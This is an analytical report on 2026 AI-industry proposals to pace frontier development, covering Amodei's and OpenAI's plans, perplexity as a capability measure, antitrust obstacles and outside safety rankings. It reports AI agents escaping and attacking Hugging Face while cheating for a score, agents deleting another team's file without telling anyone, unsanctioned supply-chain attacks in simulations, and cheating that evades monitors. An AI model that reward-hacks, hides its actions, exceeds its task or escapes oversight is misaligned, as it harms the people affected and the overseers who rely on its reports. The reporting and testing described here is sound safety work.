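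The criticism has some merit, because a company that has sold shares to the public will find it harder to explain a costly pause. But delaying a share sale doesn't slow model training, so Altman's decision is not much better evidence about safety than Amodei's. And a leading company's offer to slow down isn't necessarily a trick, since a company in last place would have more to gain from the same offer.

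### What each rival endorsed

Altman was the most specific of those who supported the essay. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reports that he agreed with Amodei, said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. His reason was that alignment has to stay ahead of capability, which was also the reason he gave for fearing a loss of control. He also told *Fortune* that the companies needed common standards for developing and testing models, and that the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules even while they competed. So he supported something close to all three steps.

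Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that he recalled his own years of warnings and repeated that he considered AGI a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons, a comparison he had also made in 2014. The comparison explains why he wants people to take AI seriously, but not why he thinks slowing down would help. His agreement also didn't commit his company to evaluators or to anything else. In 2023 he had signed the pause letter and released a new model within eight months.

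Hassabis also backed the call. He gave his clearest reasons in Dublin on 14 October, when he called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots". The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports that he thought current systems were too weak to cause major damage, but that the same weaknesses would have worse consequences as systems got stronger. He expected bigger incidents within a year or two if security didn't catch up. This is essentially Amodei's argument about the swarm, with a slightly longer timetable. Hassabis asked companies and governments to do more, but he no longer ran Google DeepMind, so his support didn't commit Google to anything.

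At the same conference, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that rogue AI had made 2026 a "sobering year", called for new laws and told the industry to get over its aversion to regulation. He also wanted AI systems to have "safety brakes" that let people slow them or shut them off, especially where they control critical infrastructure. Such brakes are a sensible protection against a faulty system but are less reliable against one that acts to prevent its own shutdown. Smith's proposals would make AI safer to use, but they would not limit how fast companies build new models.

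Neither Mark Zuckerberg nor the head of any large Chinese developer was among the chief executives who publicly supported Amodei's essay. Meta's chief scientist had signed the employees' statement in July, but it asked only for tools that might make a slowdown possible. Meta's absence matters for the second step because companies that accept a limit would face a well-funded American rival that hadn't. Chinese developers become involved only at the third step, where Amodei was relying on governments to negotiate.

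### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI had already stopped some work before its rivals began discussing a slowdown. In August it announced new security measures and said it had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards as models reached new levels of ability. Altman called the agents' escape OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. He told *Vanity Fair* that the company had paused training several times to let alignment and monitoring research catch up, and that few people had noticed.

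Someone who fears misalignment would be expected to pause training, and such pauses are rarer than delayed releases. But OpenAI's pause lasted only two weeks, and the company was dealing with an emergency it had caused. Its agents had just broken into someone else's computers, so it had legal and commercial reasons to stop and investigate, whatever its chief executive thought about extinction.

OpenAI also delayed its Astra model in early September to strengthen its safeguards, Gibson reports, but Astra was on the market by mid-month. By the end of September, OpenAI had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it hadn't met the company's safety standards. 赵 reports that Altman described the model as prone to accidents. A year earlier, he said, OpenAI could reasonably have released a slightly unsafe model, expecting nothing very bad to happen, but models had become too capable for that.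 The company had also begun testing for safety during training, not only afterwards, because models were now clever enough to break out of a closed test environment into other systems.

Withholding a finished model because it might cause accidents fits a fear of misalignment better than a fear of misuse. OpenAI also gave up some sales by doing this while it was competing hard with Anthropic. But the evidence is OpenAI's own account of a standard it set itself, and the company already had another very capable model to sell.

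Altman's two fears make his later decisions difficult to judge. He can say that he is withholding a model to prevent a loss of control, or releasing it to prevent a concentration of power. He told *Vanity Fair* that never releasing powerful models would be a disaster of the second kind. He even supported open models, which anybody can download, while predicting that they would bring a "tsunami" of cyberattacks. He thought society should accept some serious incidents in return for the freedom. This view is coherent, and it shows that he considers concentrated power worse than at least some kinds of misuse. But because he has a respectable reason for either choice, he should say in advance what would make him withhold a model or release it.

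He came close to doing so in *Fortune*, where he said OpenAI shouldn't train or release a model without a credible safety case. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Altman's would have to show that people can control and monitor the model and that it follows human intentions. If Hubinger is right that his company has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI has none either, then nobody could write such a case for a superintelligence, and by Altman's standard OpenAI shouldn't train one. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework required it to halt development only at the "Critical" level. The standard he gave in the interview was stricter, but it wasn't a written rule, and he didn't say who outside OpenAI would judge the case.

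### The White House accord and the antitrust problem

By early October the companies also had a voluntary accord on AI, led by the Trump administration. Altman called it a good start but far from enough, and said it exerted some social pressure but had no real power. The risk of embarrassment can discourage a company from breaking a voluntary agreement, but mostly when the company has little to gain by breaking it. Altman predicted that future regulation would depend heavily on what went wrong next, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and that the world would probably be unprepared for it.

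Antitrust law was an obstacle to a stronger agreement between the companies. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly can look like a cartel whatever the companies' motives are, because customers get worse products for the same money. The Act doesn't forbid a company to slow down on its own, but it makes it harder for companies to slow down together, which they had said was necessary.

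The companies' public support for Amodei's essay soon led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Altman presumably meant that safety work was too urgent to put off, but the two remarks let the plaintiffs argue that the companies knew of the legal problem and went ahead anyway.

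The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. Four executives can each decide that slowing down is wise and say so in the same week without conspiring. Altman had made it harder to argue that they acted independently by alluding to a pact with his peers in his *Fortune* interview. Even if the case fails, company lawyers will probably advise executives to say less to one another about pace, even though, on the safety argument, they should say more.

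Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Associated Press had described Amodei's original request as a narrow waiver for safety talks. "Moat-digging" means that the leading companies wanted to protect their position from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, *Washington Monthly*, 2026) calls the request a ruse but also proposes a way to organise safety talks until the government takes charge.

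Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies depends on what it limits. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of ability and a smaller rival scores 80. If all companies agree to improve by no more than 10 points a year, the leader can stay 20 points ahead while the agreement lasts. If they instead agree not to go beyond 110 without proof of safety, the leader soon has to stop and the rival can catch up. A regulator worried that a slowdown would protect the leaders should therefore check which kind of limit is proposed before rejecting it. Amodei's essay proposed limiting the rate of unchecked progress, which favours whoever is ahead unless companies can go faster by passing safety checks.

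It remained unclear how much of an obstacle antitrust law was. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection and oversight. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether the law should treat an agreed slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. One answer it offered was that existing antitrust principles are enough and no exemption is needed.

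Much of what Amodei wanted doesn't depend on whether antitrust law lets rivals agree to slow down. A company can let in evaluators, pause a training run or publish an account of an accident without its rivals' consent. Sharing test methods is also far easier to defend in court than agreeing on how fast to improve. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a joint limit on the pace of development, but the companies could avoid it without an exemption by asking Congress to set the limit, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

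## November and December 2026: two proposals for limits

On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to set such a limit. Pacing had become a popular idea in Washington and San Francisco by then, but Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". Anthropic and OpenAI published their answers within hours of each other. Both companies want to stop people from losing control of AI, but they propose different limits because their leaders disagree about how that loss of control would happen.

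### Amodei's objection to a fixed probability

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk of disaster depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether somebody can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. Whether people lose control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he wrote, people can make the risks "very small".

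This doesn't contradict the 25% he gave in 2025, because a forecaster can also estimate how likely people are to choose well. But the two claims together imply a gloomy view of people. Suppose good choices would lower the risk to 2% and bad ones would raise it to 40%. If q is the chance of bad choices, an overall risk of 25% requires

2% × (1 − q) + 40% × q = 25%,

which makes q about 61%. Even if bad choices made disaster certain, q would have to be 23%. The 2% and 40% are invented, and Amodei's 25% reportedly included job losses. Still, anybody who thinks good choices make the risk very small, and who puts the total at 25%, must expect bad choices fairly often. On this reading Amodei's number is largely a forecast of how companies and governments will behave, his own company included.

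His claim also assumes that people know what the right choices are. They mostly do for misuse, but this is much less clear for misalignment, as Hubinger admitted in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence theory of alignment" and objects that Amodei asserts it without argument. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But if aligning a superintelligence requires a discovery that nobody has made, carefully applying known methods won't be enough.

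Amodei and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disagree mainly about how long that discovery would take. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown probably requires an international agreement. Amodei puts the lead at 6 to 12 months at most, according to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*. American companies can use that lead to give researchers a few extra months, but no American law can provide five years if researchers need that long.

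Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race no matter what, and then only as fast as the competition required.

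### The race to the top

If the risk depends on choices, a careful company can also lower it by changing what other companies choose. Amodei calls this the "race to the top", and it is his main defence of building the technology he warns about. Anthropic is supposed to show that a responsible practice is possible, and market pressure is then supposed to push its rivals to adopt it. Amodei says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

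His best example is recruitment. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A company in the lead can do more to push the others to improve, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that a company in second place can still have some influence.

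Mowshowitz uses both admissions against him. Mowshowitz argues that by staying at the frontier to set an example, Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks even the "top" is woefully inadequate, so the world gets a faster race with too little protection. And if a company can influence others from second place, it has less need to be first. He also has a smaller doubt about the recruitment story. Candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, and rivals may then overestimate how much recruits care.

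The history of safety frameworks supports both men. Rivals soon followed Anthropic in publishing one, as Amodei's theory predicts, but publishing a framework demands fairly little of a company. Promising to pause unilaterally demands much more, and Anthropic dropped its own promise. Recruits may favor a company that tests its models thoroughly, but many of them also want to work on the most capable models, and customers want to buy them. So market pressure can spread good habits among companies that keep racing, but it is poorly suited to making them slow down. Amodei seems to accept this, since he now wants a law to slow them down.

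### Five principles for a law

Amodei's outline would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh and Lifland set out its five principles.

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Require tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and let the government block releases, training and internal use |
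| Embedded evaluators | Make every frontier company give outside assessors roughly the access its employees have |
| Speed limit | Make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones |
| Pacing the frontier | Block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security |

The biggest change since Amodei's June proposal is that the government could act before a release, which addresses fears of misalignment much better. Power over releases alone would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. None of the five principles deals directly with mass unemployment or a government that uses AI to seize power.

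Lifland supports the first three principles and the power to block, but he doubts that a well-defined procedure can prevent the arbitrary judgements Amodei wants to avoid, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. The fifth principle has the same problem, because someone must decide whether safety has kept up with ability. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could probably check such a cap more easily, though they would learn less from it about whether a particular model is dangerous.

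The speed limit is the newest part of the outline. Amodei thinks recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, and that people are wrong to treat it as either happening or not. At one extreme, companies have for years used AI for dull jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, which he calls "full RSI", an AI would build its successor, which would build its own successor, without human intervention or understanding. He wrote that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it. He uses a waiting period to draw a line between the two, giving people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one.

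A wait delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the older model in the meantime. Suppose the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did. A wait of W days then delays the next model by

W × (1 − 1/s) days.

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait delays research by 20 days and a 14-day wait delays it by about 5. If the model makes research three times as fast, the delays are 40 days and about 9 days. The formula is a simplification, but it shows that the wait slows companies most when AI is speeding up research most. This is an attractive feature because that is also when people are most likely to lose track of what their systems are doing.

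Amodei's outline has a loophole, because only a model with "significantly" greater capabilities triggers the wait. A company could make a series of small improvements, none large enough to count, and use each one immediately. To prevent this, a regulator would have to add the improvements together.

### A danger that alignment wouldn't remove

Altman and Brockman start from a different danger in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their central claim is that even if developers build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

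A government might ask a perfectly aligned AI system to redesign its banking rules. The system would have the same goals as the citizens and would explain its plan honestly, but the explanation might run to 40,000 pages that no economist could follow. Ministers could reject the plan, and the system would obey, but they would have no good grounds for rejecting or accepting it. If the system's plans worked well for ten years, ministers would probably stop reading the explanations.

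People in this example have lost control because the system is so much more capable than they are. The cause is neither misuse nor misalignment, since no criminal has used the system and its goals were right from the start. If a company solved alignment and blocked every terrorist, this danger would remain. Loss of control could happen even with a single AI and no rivals.

One could object that the claim depends on a narrow meaning of "perfectly aligned". If people want above all to stay in charge, a perfectly aligned system would try to keep them in charge. It would look for plans they could understand and refuse to act on any others. On that definition, a system that left people without control would hardly count as aligned.

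The objection weakens OpenAI's claim but doesn't defeat it. People want cures and cheap energy as well as control. If a system held back every plan they couldn't understand, they would go without much of what they asked for and be tempted to tell it to go ahead. A very large gap in ability would also make misalignment harder to detect, because nobody can confirm that a system is perfectly aligned without understanding it fairly well.

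This resembles the gradual dependence that Altman described to bankers in July 2025. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that he named two other risks in September. He returned to this one in early November, when he warned against surrendering decisions to advanced systems, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*. He therefore didn't invent it in reply to Amodei's essay. On 30 November he added a remedy, which he hadn't offered the bankers.

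The right remedy depends on what causes the danger. Amodei thinks that careful training and inspection can keep a very capable system under control, and that companies mainly need enough time to do this well. If Altman and Brockman are right, time and care aren't enough, and people also have to limit how far AI's capabilities exceed their own.

### OpenAI's moving limits

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises two principles that OpenAI proposes. The first would limit how capable superintelligence can be relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. The second would require a company to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. Altman and Brockman think that society must decide how far superintelligence should eventually exceed human intelligence.

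The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible place to begin because monitoring helps with both dangers. It can catch a misaligned model planning something harmful, and it shows whether people still understand what an aligned model is doing. Companies could therefore accept the first step without agreeing on which danger is greater.

Amodei's waiting period limits how fast AI can advance, while OpenAI's thresholds limit how capable it can become. A company could obey a 90-day wait every time and still eventually build a system far beyond human understanding. It could also obey OpenAI's limits and reach each one as fast as it liked. Amodei's fifth principle also blocks models at certain levels of ability, so the proposals overlap and a law could easily combine them.

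OpenAI also views competition more favourably than Amodei does. Altman and Brockman wrote that, from a commercial perspective, it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they also want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. They see competition as a protection against concentrated power that also pushes companies to be less careful, which is why they want many companies to stop at the same line rather than fewer companies.

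OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, does not specify where the line should be. Constantin notes that it contains no first limit, no body to check that companies comply and no consequence for those that don't. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, calls the post a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

Downes's criticism is a little harsh for an opening proposal, since companies have to agree that they want limits before they can argue about numbers, but it is right about the proposal's present effect. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to say the same. Nobody can hold a company to this until somebody defines what counts as surrendering control. In the banking rules example, each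 minister could sincerely say that people were still in charge.

### Perplexity as a measure

OpenAI did suggest a way to measure ability. Its measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen before. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Suppose that for three tokens in a row, a model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. Its perplexity on those tokens is

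(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4.

On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect one would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of the perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

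A good predictor can also compress text. A computer needs one bit to record something with a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4 and three for 1/8, so it could store the three tokens in six bits with the first model's help and in three bits with the second's. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, bases his case for perplexity on this connection in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a huge amount of text. For example, a model that can follow a proof will be much better at predicting its next line. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

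Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, although he recognised that this would show competitors where the company stood. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measured them on its internal source code. The scores below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts them on the assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

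| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.14 |
| The level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Only 0.08 separates GPT-3.5 from GPT-4 in the table, and the next important level is about the same distance below the model that made the mathematical breakthroughs. A limit would need to be precise to within about a hundredth, and so would inspectors' measurements. OpenAI's proposal gives no number, but it could have suggested that nobody go below 0.70 without proof of safety, because OpenAI's chief scientist had already identified that region as important.

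Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of the measures needed for pacing. He quotes a METR employee who thought it much better than counting computing power alone, since companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power. A cap on perplexity would cover those gains, which a cap on computing power would miss.

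### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He thanks Pachocki for the figures, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and offers to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

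One problem is that loss misses much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, developers teach a model to solve science problems and write code through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. Loss covers only pretraining, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov and colleagues tried to estimate how large this gap is. They compared models that anybody can download, using an index of ability from the research group Epoch AI. Among models with the same underlying perplexity, ability still grew about 52% as fast as it did at the leading edge of open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The real slowdown could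 be smaller, because companies facing a cap would put more effort into the other methods.

Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game. For example, a company could leave one kind of text out of its training data so that its model did badly on a test made of that text but was just as capable at everything else. OpenAI's choice of its own source code is a related problem, because rivals can't run their models on it. A shared limit would need a test that inspectors could give to every model and that no company could train for or against.

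His remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This may be the most serious of the three for anyone who fears misalignment, because it could encourage the kind of training most likely to teach a model bad behavior. Rewarding a model for results also rewards it for finding shortcuts, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score by cheating.

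These are strong arguments against relying on loss alone, but by Kaplan's own account, Pachocki wanted each company to adopt common limits based on loss "and other measurements", and to hold back at each limit until it could understand and monitor AI well enough. Companies could add tests of finished models, which would catch most of what reinforcement learning contributes.

Perplexity also doesn't measure people in any useful way, which matters particularly for OpenAI's diagnosis because Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable AI is relative to people. Humans are bad at guessing the next token, and language models overtook them at it years ago, long before anybody worried that a chatbot was beyond human understanding. Perplexity can show that one model is more capable than another, but not how much of a model's work people can still follow, which OpenAI's first threshold depends on.

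### What Anthropic did on its own

Alongside his outline, Amodei described several steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining would begin in January instead of November, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying he was ready to wait longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by then.

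Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers can use the model for safety and security work but won't use it to make future models more capable. Separately, the company paused the general release of new frontier models, intending to resume once its filters against misuse improved (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). More than 100 employees were moving to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Parekh adds that they included some of the most senior people working on capabilities.

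The delayed training and the paused releases address different dangers, though some headlines treated them as one event. Pausing releases protects against misuse by customers, while delaying pretraining also protects against a misaligned model inside the company and theft of the weights. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic takes misalignment seriously than its restriction of Mythos Preview in April was.

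Lifland's group used a computer model of AI progress to estimate how much a waiting period would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei suggests for law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, as Anthropic adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

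These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. The first row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small, and the second that the wait lasts throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week delay to pretraining is much less effective, because Anthropic's researchers keep working during it and the later training run can use whatever they discover. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

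Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a company that starts six weeks late may lose customers to a rival even if the arrival of dangerous AI hardly changes. The delay, which got the most headlines, seems to have hurt Anthropic more and slowed AI less than the 14-day wait would if the company kept to it.

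The wait is also less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants in law, a difference he acknowledged, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). The gap suggests how much a leader who fears losing control of AI will give up without a law, though it is reasonable to ask more of everybody than of oneself alone. Parekh reports that Amodei described the voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026).

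Anthropic's share price rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, according to Parekh, less than two weeks after the company began selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports the rise alongside mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic once counted as its closest ally. The rise makes it harder to describe the delay as a painful sacrifice, but it doesn't prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, since shares move for many reasons and investors may have liked the prospect of rules for Anthropic's rivals.

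OpenAI's evidence of restraint was older. In their post, Altman and Brockman pointed to the company's pause in September, which they said had come "at a real competitive cost". Publishing its perplexity scores also put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because rivals could learn from them, but it didn't slow anything down.

### What the companies wanted from Congress

The two companies asked for different kinds of rules. Amodei wants Congress to pass a law with penalties. OpenAI described its post as a starting point for shared safety standards and addressed much of it to other laboratories. Revell reports that Altman had welcomed the idea of a federal safety framework in September. That month he also told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards. So he wasn't against legislation, but he left open whether the new limits should have the force of law.

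Amodei was more specific about how a federal bill should treat state laws. He wrote that it should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He had also opposed the 2025 attempt to ban state AI laws. OpenAI and Google both asked that year for federal rules to replace state ones, so a bill that left states free to go further would be harder for them to support.

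The bills that Amodei backed by name were about China. Mowshowitz lists three, MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security, which Amodei wanted Congress to include in its annual defence bill. They belong to the part of his plan that has changed least since his 2023 testimony. They would cost Anthropic little, because it had already stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies.

Amodei's position on liability would cost Anthropic more. He wrote that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody is harmed. He also wrote that lawsuits alone are not enough. In the debate over SB 1047, Anthropic had preferred liability to enforcement before any harm occurs, and Amodei now wants both.

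## Company conduct measured against the causes named

Most of the evidence about what AI companies do comes from the companies themselves, which decide what tests to publish and what delays to announce. By December 2026, outsiders had also tested or graded several companies by the same methods, which allows a fairer comparison of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI. Most testers still list SpaceXSI, Musk's company, as xAI or SpaceXAI.

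### How often the agents cheat

On 1 December Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems for security problems, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking, or cheating to satisfy the scorer. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

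| Company | Leading model tested | How often it cheated | Another of its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | GPT-6.2 Sol, 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Claude Opus 5, 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| SpaceXSI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | – |

The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic could be partly luck. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for it. Luck can't explain the difference between either company and SpaceXSI. Musk has argued since 2023 that dishonest AI is the dangerous kind, and his company's model cheated in about half of its runs. Google's results vary most, but its Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, did far better than the older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

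This ranking warrants caution. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. In 2024 its co-founder Zico Kolter joined the board of OpenAI, which came first in the ranking. Gray Swan publishes its data but keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which is sensible but makes the results harder for others to check.

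A low score on ordinary tasks also doesn't guarantee good behaviour on other tasks. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model would go beyond its instructions during a hacking exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches a target by tampering with software or a supplier that the target relies on. AISI switched off the filters meant to block such behaviour and had another AI model simulate the surroundings, so the attacks harmed nobody.

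OpenAI may have fixed the problem in the ten weeks between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But an agent could also be careful with shared files and still break rules when its task is to hack something. Rule-breaking during a hacking task is closer to the attack on Hugging Face and more relevant to Altman's fear of losing control.

An agent may also cheat without the testers noticing. In an earlier study, AISI used an automated monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions, and treated the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor could miss cases. Cheating gets harder to detect as models get better at hiding it, so a fall in detected cheating is evidence of less cheating only if detection keeps up.

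### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, has independent experts grade companies on safety twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies in six areas. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the overall scores, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. Musk's company fell from fourth place to seventh and received an F.

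The index covers governance and openness as well as technical risk, so a company can score well for publishing a good policy even if its models misbehave. It also predates the Astra models and the autumn's calls to slow down. Its ranking still mostly agrees with Gray Swan's, even though the index relies heavily on what companies write and Gray Swan tests what their agents do. Anthropic and OpenAI swap places at the top, Google comes third, and SpaceXSI is far behind.

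The reviewers found little difference between the leading companies on promises to stop, which matter most for misalignment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that they found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic's first place is therefore better evidence that the other companies did worse than that Anthropic is safe. The retreats are a matter of record, though the institute would naturally take them seriously because it had itself called for a pause.

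The reviewers also criticised the companies' move into military work. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta used to ban military uses but gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. The reversal is consistent with Amodei's wish to arm democracies against dictatorships. It fits less well with Altman's fear that one country will use AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, although he may trust his own country not to do so.

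Safety staff and spending would be another useful measure, but the companies don't report either in a standard way. OpenAI once promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment, and Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety work in November, but a share of computing power can't be compared with a number of employees. Each company also decides whether to count researchers as safety staff when their work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, improves both safety and sales.

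### The Astra models and the "Critical" rating

The most important outside evidence on misuse concerns OpenAI. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. No model had beaten AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and without deliberately leaving a way in.

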